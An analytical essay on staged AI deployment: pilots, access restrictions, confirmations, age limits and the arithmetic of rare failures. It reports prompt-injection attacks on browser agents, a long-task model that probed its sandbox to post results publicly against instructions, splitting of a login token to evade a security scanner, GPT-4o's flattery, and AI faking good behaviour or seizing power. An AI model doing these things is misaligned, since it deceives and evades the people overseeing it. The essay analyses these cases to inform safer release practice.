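A cap on conversation length inconveniences users and can also put them at risk, because the chatbot loses any warning signs along with the rest of the earlier conversation. If someone describes suicidal plans and then starts a new conversation with a question about medicines, the question may look harmless.

OpenAI instead carries some information from one conversation to the next. In rare high-risk cases, a model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In tests that spanned several conversations, the May 2026 safety updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also prompts users to take breaks during very long sessions, and it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would pass sensitive conversations to models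 that reason before they answer. These measures let people continue talking, but the notes and the rerouting work only if the software detects the danger.

A limit on conversation length would not have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o, because its faults were visible in single replies. It also wouldn't prevent an invented fact, a wrong dose or a harmful answer at the start of a conversation. A developer who sees few failures under a short cap learns only about short conversations. Replaying past conversations to test a new model won't show how the model handles long ones if the cap prevented them.

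### Small pilots and restricted access

A developer can instead allow a few people the full range of use. In August 2025 Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan try a version of Claude that could click and type in their web browsers. The main danger was prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In Anthropic's tests, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

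With a failure rate that high under attack, a small pilot was sensible. It could also reveal moderately rare faults. If each user gave the assistant ten tasks a day for 30 days, the pilot would cover 300,000 tasks, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. The chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million would be only 3%.

Attacks are harder to study in a small pilot, because a criminal has little reason to plant instructions for a chatbot whose 1,000 users are scattered across the internet. A product with 100 million users is a much better target. A pilot may therefore have few failures because it has few attackers, and the failure rate could rise with the number of users even if the software stays the same.

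A pilot makes other people wait for access. Limiting the number of users also doesn't protect those in the pilot, who face the same failure rate per task as they would in a full release, including on the first task.

Sometimes a developer restricts access because of what users might do with a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Restricting access reduces misuse by strangers, as long as nobody steals or leaks it, but does not make the model behave better for approved users. Small software firms outside the group also have to wait for access while better-known companies check their code.

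OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a still narrower release. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it learned to improve its tests, training and monitoring, and later restored limited access.

### Blocked sites and required confirmations

Anthropic's browser pilot limited the assistant's functions too. It blocked the assistant from some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. The assistant also needed the user's confirmation before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

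Blocking an assistant from certain websites, such as banking sites, is like keeping a driverless car off freeways. If the block works, the assistant can't move money on a banking site, even if it misreads a page. But the user gets no help with banking, and the developer doesn't learn how the assistant would behave on those sites. The block also depends on a correct list of sites, and it doesn't protect against problems elsewhere on the web. Instructions hidden in an ordinary email could still lead the assistant to delete messages or reveal private information.

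Asking users to confirm an action restricts them less than blocking it would, since they can still complete the task. But the user then has the same role as a safety driver, and may stop checking once errors become rare. Users who are asked too often may also start approving everything by habit, so it is probably better to reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo.

Neither limit affects what the chatbot writes. A chatbot that can't open a bank's website can still give bad financial advice in its first reply, and no confirmation box will appear, because giving advice is not an action on the user's account.

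### Age limits

Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, combined limits on age, time and function. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by November 25 and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company was facing lawsuits over harm to young users. Salmani and Lewis describe one in which the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that a chatbot had failed to redirect suicidal discussions.

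Barring minors from open-ended chat prevents harmful replies there from the first message onward, which a cap on conversation length cannot do, but it works only for minors whom the company correctly identifies. It also ends harmless conversations, which may distress a teenager who relied on a character for company.

OpenAI has kept open-ended chat for teenagers and added protections, including stricter blocking of self-harm content and parental controls. Teenagers lose less this way than if open-ended chat were removed, but they depend on the safeguards working. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts produced no alerts to parents, which is a reason for caution, although OpenAI disputes the result.

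Both approaches require the company to know who is under 18. OpenAI (2025) described plans for a system that predicts whether a user is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would miss ten minors and restrict 45 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. A stricter setting would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

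Even a perfect age check would leave the fault in place for adults. If a chatbot tends to encourage dangerous beliefs in long, emotional conversations, a vulnerable user is exposed to that fault again when they turn 18.

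## The case for starting narrow, premise by premise

The usual argument for starting narrow has five premises:

1. Tests before release miss some failures.
2. Wider use brings more of those failures.
3. A limited rollout reveals a useful share of them while they do less harm.
4. The developer notices these failures and repairs the faults before widening the release.
5. What the developer learns in the narrow setting holds in the wide one.

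If all five premises are true, a developer should release a system narrowly and widen the release in steps. The premises about testing and wider use are hard to dispute. The other three are true of only some failures, and much of the disagreement about early release arises because people have different failures in mind.

### What tests miss

In 2026, OpenAI gave a model for long tasks only to some of its own staff, and their use of it exposed failures that tests can miss. On one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the task's public instructions were to submit them to a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to block outside access, then found one and submitted the results publicly. On another task, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token,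 so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

Earlier models usually stopped when they hit an obstacle, so testers had little reason to check what a model would do after an hour of being blocked.

One objection is that tests keep improving, and that developers can now replay real conversations before a release. But better tests reduce the number of missed failures without eliminating them, and they work best on behaviour that somebody has already seen. An objection that is harder to answer is that companies sometimes release a system even after testers spot a problem, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Wider use does not prevent such decisions.

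The premise that wider use produces more failures follows from the formula np, where n is the number of uses and p is the failure rate, as long as p stays about the same. But exposure begins before public release. OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox while only a limited group of staff had access to it, so keeping the public out would not have prevented that failure.

### What a pilot of 1,000 people can detect

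Suppose a developer lets 1,000 people try a new chatbot and each holds 100 conversations, which makes 100,000 in all. If failures are independent, the pilot's chances are as follows:

| Failure rate per conversation | Expected failures in the pilot | Chance of at least one | Failures a day at a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | virtually 100% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | virtually 100% | 100,000 |
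| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% | 100 |

A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a pilot of 100,000 conversations, although it would happen about 1,000 times a day in a full service that handles a billion conversations a day. Even a pilot of that size with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 33,000, at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

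Whether the pilot reveals a "useful share" depends on whether one counts failures or the faults that cause them. Suppose the chatbot has ten faults with failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, ten more between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On average the pilot reveals about 22 of them. If engineers repair all 22, the overall failure rate falls by 99%, from about 4,300 per million conversations to 43, which is a very good result for a small pilot. But a billion conversations on the first day of full release would still produce about 43,000 failures and reveal about 40 faults that did not appear in the pilot.

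The 100,000 conversations are also less varied than they sound, because they come from only 1,000 people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. A pilot of 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people on average, with a 22% chance of including none. Ten times as many conversations with the same people would hardly change this.

Some pilots are even narrower. According to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026), only about 20 vetted partners could use GPT-5.6 during its preview. If each partner had 1,000 staff who used the model five times a day, the preview would get as much use in one day as the 1,000-person pilot did in total. But the users would still come from only about 20 organisations, and probably none would be teenagers in distress.

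### Failures before the developer responds

Defenders of gradual growth can accept all of this and reply that a pilot doesn't have to reveal rare faults, because the point of growing slowly is to limit the damage when those faults appear.

If people use a system u times a day and each use fails with probability p, there are up failures a day. If the developer takes T days to respond after the first sign of trouble, the number of failures in the meantime is

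daily use × failure rate × response time = upT

For a failure rate of 1 in a million, this gives:

| Uses a day | Failures a day | Failures in three days | Failures in eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| 100 million | 100 | 300 | 5,600 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 3,000 | 56,000 |

The fault and the developer's speed are the same in every row, but the fault causes three failures at a million uses a day and 3,000 at a billion.

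The same reasoning shows how fast a developer can safely grow. Suppose it holds daily use at u for D days and sees no failures. By the rule of three, p is probably no higher than 3/(uD). The developer then multiplies daily use by g. If failures begin, the expected number before it responds is at most

gu × 3/(uD) × T = 3gT/D

The u cancels out, so the limit is the same for a small service as for a large one. With stages of 30 days, tenfold growth and a three-day response, the limit is 3 failures. If the developer jumps from a million uses a day to a billion, g is 1,000 and the limit is 300. Slow repairs matter just as much. If the response takes eight weeks, as Waymo's school-bus repair did, tenfold growth after a 30-day stage allows 56 failures, and getting back down to 3 would take stages of 560 days, which few companies would wait through.

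This is a strong argument for growing in steps, but it counts only the failures that happen after the first sign of trouble. If only one failure in 100 leads to a report, about 100 failures will happen before the first report, whether the system has a thousand users or a billion. A larger service reaches that number sooner, but growing slowly doesn't reduce it, and only better monitoring can.

A three-day response is realistic for a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the first fix for GPT-4o came about three days after the rollout began. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each person had one conversation a week and the update caused harmful flattery in 1% of those conversations, three days would produce about 2 million failures. A release to 1% of users would have cut that to about 21,000,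 provided someone noticed the problem just as quickly.

### Noticing, repairing and the pressure to widen

Two decisions made the flattery in GPT-4o harder to catch. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it, so users had no particular reason to look for one. OpenAI also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and its early view was that together they may have caused the flattery.

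Commercial pressure is harder to document because companies seldom admit to it, but the timing of a release can hint at it. Companies can see the subscribers they lose and the features that sit idle during a delay, but not the failures it prevents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give its new model to a limited set of organisations first, and to ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers "in the coming days". OpenAI could have changed its mind, but it announced the wider release before the narrow one had produced any results. A stage that short can catch a glaring fault or give some organisations a head start, but a developer can't learn much about rare failures from it.

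The best evidence that developers do act on warnings is OpenAI's response to the failures of its long-running model. After the sandbox incident and others like it, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. Because each step may look harmless alone, it also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and all the ones they missed were of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get round the safeguards over the next several weeks.

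This is close to how a limited rollout should work, but the replays covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, and Waymo's repairs show how a fix for known situations can fail in a new one. OpenAI was also pausing a tool for its own staff. Pausing a product that a billion people use, and some pay for, would be a much harder decision.

One remedy is to let someone other than the developer decide when to widen access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, not developers, run a system of access tiers based on what each user wants the model for. Governments already make some decisions about widening access. The US Commerce Department cleared the wider release of GPT-5.6, and California will decide when Waymo's cars may return to its freeways. A regulator loses no subscribers by waiting, but it also sees less of the data than the developer does,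 and it may be too cautious because the public blames it for failures and rarely for delays.

### From the narrow setting to the wide one

A limited rollout provides little evidence about whatever it excludes. Waymo learned little about freeways from city streets, and Microsoft learned little about long conversations from short ones. Suppose the 1,000-person pilot goes perfectly and rules out failure rates above 1 in 33,000. The developer then gives the chatbot access to users' mailboxes, a use about which the pilot provided no evidence. If this use makes up 10% of all conversations and fails once in 1,000 times, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, more than three times the highest rate the pilot had not ruled out.

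A developer can reduce the problem by lifting one limit at a time. If it adds new users, longer conversations and mailbox access on the same day and failures rise, it won't know which change to reverse. It can also test conditions outside a limit before lifting it, as Waymo does when it sends cars onto freeways with specialists at the wheel. Both methods help only with differences between limited and wider use that the developer has thought of.

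A new model raises the same difficulty even if its users don't change. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models and other training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This caution is sensible, and it implies a limit on how much developers can learn from any single release about the next.

### Iterative deployment and staged release

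OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In 2019 it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses. It now thinks such caution suits a world in which artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), arrives in one sudden jump, because a company can then only practise for it. OpenAI instead sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one. OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt and to let people enjoy the benefits sooner.

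A company can deploy iteratively without limiting its rollout, by releasing a series of slightly better models, each to everybody at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was the latest of five major updates in under a year, and it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days. OpenAI could learn from each update, but releasing them in a series did not reduce the number of people who encountered a given fault before the company responded.

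The term "staged release" dates from GPT-2. Over nine months in 2019, OpenAI published the weights (the numbers that make the model work) of increasingly powerful versions, and looked for problems between releases. Today's leading companies mostly keep their weights private and let people use the models over the internet, so the term has become vaguer. It now usually means giving trusted users access first, or initially withholding some functions, such as further training by customers.

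Staging a release in this way matters more when a model is a large advance, or when the company's tests and safeguards are weak, because that is when the company most needs a second chance to find its mistakes. It is hardly necessary for a small improvement on a model that is already public, or for a company that can reliably find dangerous abilities before release and block misuse afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises similar earlier work, including a recommendation by Seger and colleagues against unrestricted release of the most capable models. They proposed staged release and restricted access instead.

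OpenAI's approach depends on dangers growing about as steadily as usefulness does. That assumption looks weaker after September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. People's use of earlier models was therefore limited evidence about what would happen once a model reached that level. OpenAI does allow for exceptions, and says it may restrict a model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies the model has developed, if the model's risks ever outweigh its benefits.

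### Is the public the right group to keep waiting?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, objects to delay for a different reason. The worry is that AI could seize power, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. A company first uses a new model internally to speed up its AI research. That model helps build a more capable successor and so shapes the successor's goals. If those goals are bad, the trouble begins inside the company, and a safety check before public release comes too late.

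A long delay before public release widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Officials and outside researchers have less chance to understand the technology, fewer people can use it for defence, and power becomes more concentrated. The author guesses that giving access to selected partners would miss most of the benefits of a public release, and tentatively advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

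The author takes seriously the objection that public release lets rivals use a model for their own AI research, calling this "plausibly the biggest downside". The author also thinks that delaying release probably helps against misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the following one to five years, and is likely to do harm in the long run, because society would be less prepared when a much stronger model appeared.

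This is a good argument against treating a limit on public access as a limit on all risk, but a less convincing one for relying on public use to expose the danger. The post itself warns that a sufficiently capable AI might fake good behaviour, and such an AI could behave well for a billion users too. The objection is also stronger the longer the delay. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without a public release, which may well have left outsiders behind. A delay of a few days, as with GPT-6 Astra, puts them at very little disadvantage.

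### The comparison with drug trials

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, thinks AI companies release their products too early. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), Mizrahi calls "gradual iterative deployment" an empty phrase and imagines a drug company using it about a medicine with known safety problems. Nobody would accept that from a drug company, which has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and tests it on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wants AI companies to carry the same burden of proof.

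The comparison with drug trials supports starting narrow more than it opposes it, since drug trials also proceed in phases. Mizrahi adds consent and a requirement to pass each phase before starting the next. Even drug trials miss rare effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Mizrahi notes that researchers run fourth-phase trials after approval to study larger populations and long-term effects.

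Unlike an approved medicine, a chatbot also changes every few months. Requiring a full trial for every update would delay safety fixes as well as harmful changes. A reasonable compromise might be to require full trials for new abilities and shorter ones for small changes, but OpenAI counted "no such thing as a 'small' launch" among the lessons it drew from the GPT-4o update, which was supposed to be a small change.

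Companies can get consent more easily from users than from other people their systems affect. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would consider an extra "alpha" phase for users who opt in. These users would be close to Mizrahi's informed volunteers, but they would need honest information about the system's weaknesses. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limitations. But a road worker cannot opt out when a driverless car being tested enters a closed lane, and neither can the victim of a cyberattack that somebody planned with a chatbot.

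### Failures that come too late or stay hidden

Iteration means trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, asks what happens when people can't see what goes wrong. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown this benefit, but the harm to people's minds took decades to appear. Similarly, a month-long pilot would not reveal a chatbot's effect on how well teenagers will think for themselves at 30, however many people took part.

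A developer can also hide problems from itself. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so fewer errors appear but customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training AI on people's ratings has the same flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the rater. Such training may fix some problems, but it makes the remaining ones harder to see. The GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up ratings in training, is a mild example.

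The essay argues that if iteration works for AI, people will probably be fine anyway, so those who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases in which it doesn't. This is sound advice on where to direct research, but it gives little indication of how common those cases are, and the essay does not claim that iteration usually fails.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) roughly estimates the chance that a hypothetical, very careful team could make a powerful AI "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Its guesses are that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The paper calls such a project reckless but holds that nobody can know in advance that it would fail.

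Wentworth replied that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad motives, but can't check that it really does so. Wentworth added that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually end up measuring neither. But Wentworth also allowed that market feedback can work when enough customers can recognise a problem. A wide release is therefore a good way to find failures only when users can recognise them.

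### Where the views part

People who disagree about early release often agree about the statistics but differ on how bad a single failure could be, whether anyone would notice it or could reverse it, and who would suffer. OpenAI's case for learning from use depends on most failures being small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Wentworth is concerned with failures that are neither. Mizrahi objects that the people harmed never agreed to it, and the AI Futures author fears a disaster that would start with a company's own use of its models.

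Whether a company can reverse a release depends partly on how it released the system. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using copies of the flattering version indefinitely. Even a small leak can be permanent. When the long-running model posted its results publicly, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak did no harm because what it revealed was a better way to train a small language model.

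The answers differ for a wrong answer from a chatbot, a driverless car in a work zone, and a catastrophic misuse:

| | Wrong answer | Car in a work zone | Catastrophic misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How bad one failure may be | Usually trivial, occasionally fatal | Could kill several people | Could kill thousands |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, if the user finds out in time | Yes, unless the car hits someone | No |
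| Will anyone notice? | Often not | Usually, and quickly | Yes, but too late |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the user | Passengers, road workers, other drivers | Mostly people who never used the model |

Releasing a chatbot early and widening access quickly is reasonable when its failures are ordinary wrong answers, because one failure rarely does much harm and a long delay would deprive people of many right answers. But users don't report mistakes they don't recognise, so the developer has to check a random sample of replies itself. Medical advice needs more caution, because the harm from a wrong dose may be irreversible and the user is poorly equipped to spot the error.

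A car in a work zone is easy to notice, so a fast response is valuable. According to NHTSA, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20, 2026, nine days after the first and one day after five more. If Waymo had restricted freeway driving there immediately after the first incident, it would have prevented those five. The road workers had not agreed to take part in a trial, which is a good reason to require evidence from closed courses and supervised driving before the cars return. Growing slowly also makes sense, because a fleet that enters a few closed lanes before anyone reacts is much less likely to kill someone than one that enters hundreds.

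For a catastrophic misuse, the response-time argument fails, because the first failure may be the disaster. Suppose one conversation in 10 billion would help somebody carry out an attack that kills thousands. At a billion conversations a day, such a conversation would occur every ten days on average. The 1,000-person pilot would have a one-in-100,000 chance of including one. Ruling out a rate that high would take 30 billion conversations without a catastrophe, which would require a month of the full release whose safety is in doubt.

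Limited access can still help because vetted users are much less likely to attempt an attack, so choosing them lowers the failure rate itself. They can also use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses, and Axios adds that the company kept its most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

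A limit with this purpose shouldn't end just because the pilot went well, since vetted users were never likely to attack anyone. It makes more sense to lift it after defenders have fixed the flaws they found and the safeguards have withstood people paid to break them. This may work better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because software firms can patch a flaw in days, while protecting people against a biological weapon takes longer. AI Futures suggests that biological misuse is nevertheless easier to block, because refusing dangerous requests about biology hampers defenders less than refusing dangerous requests about cyberattacks.
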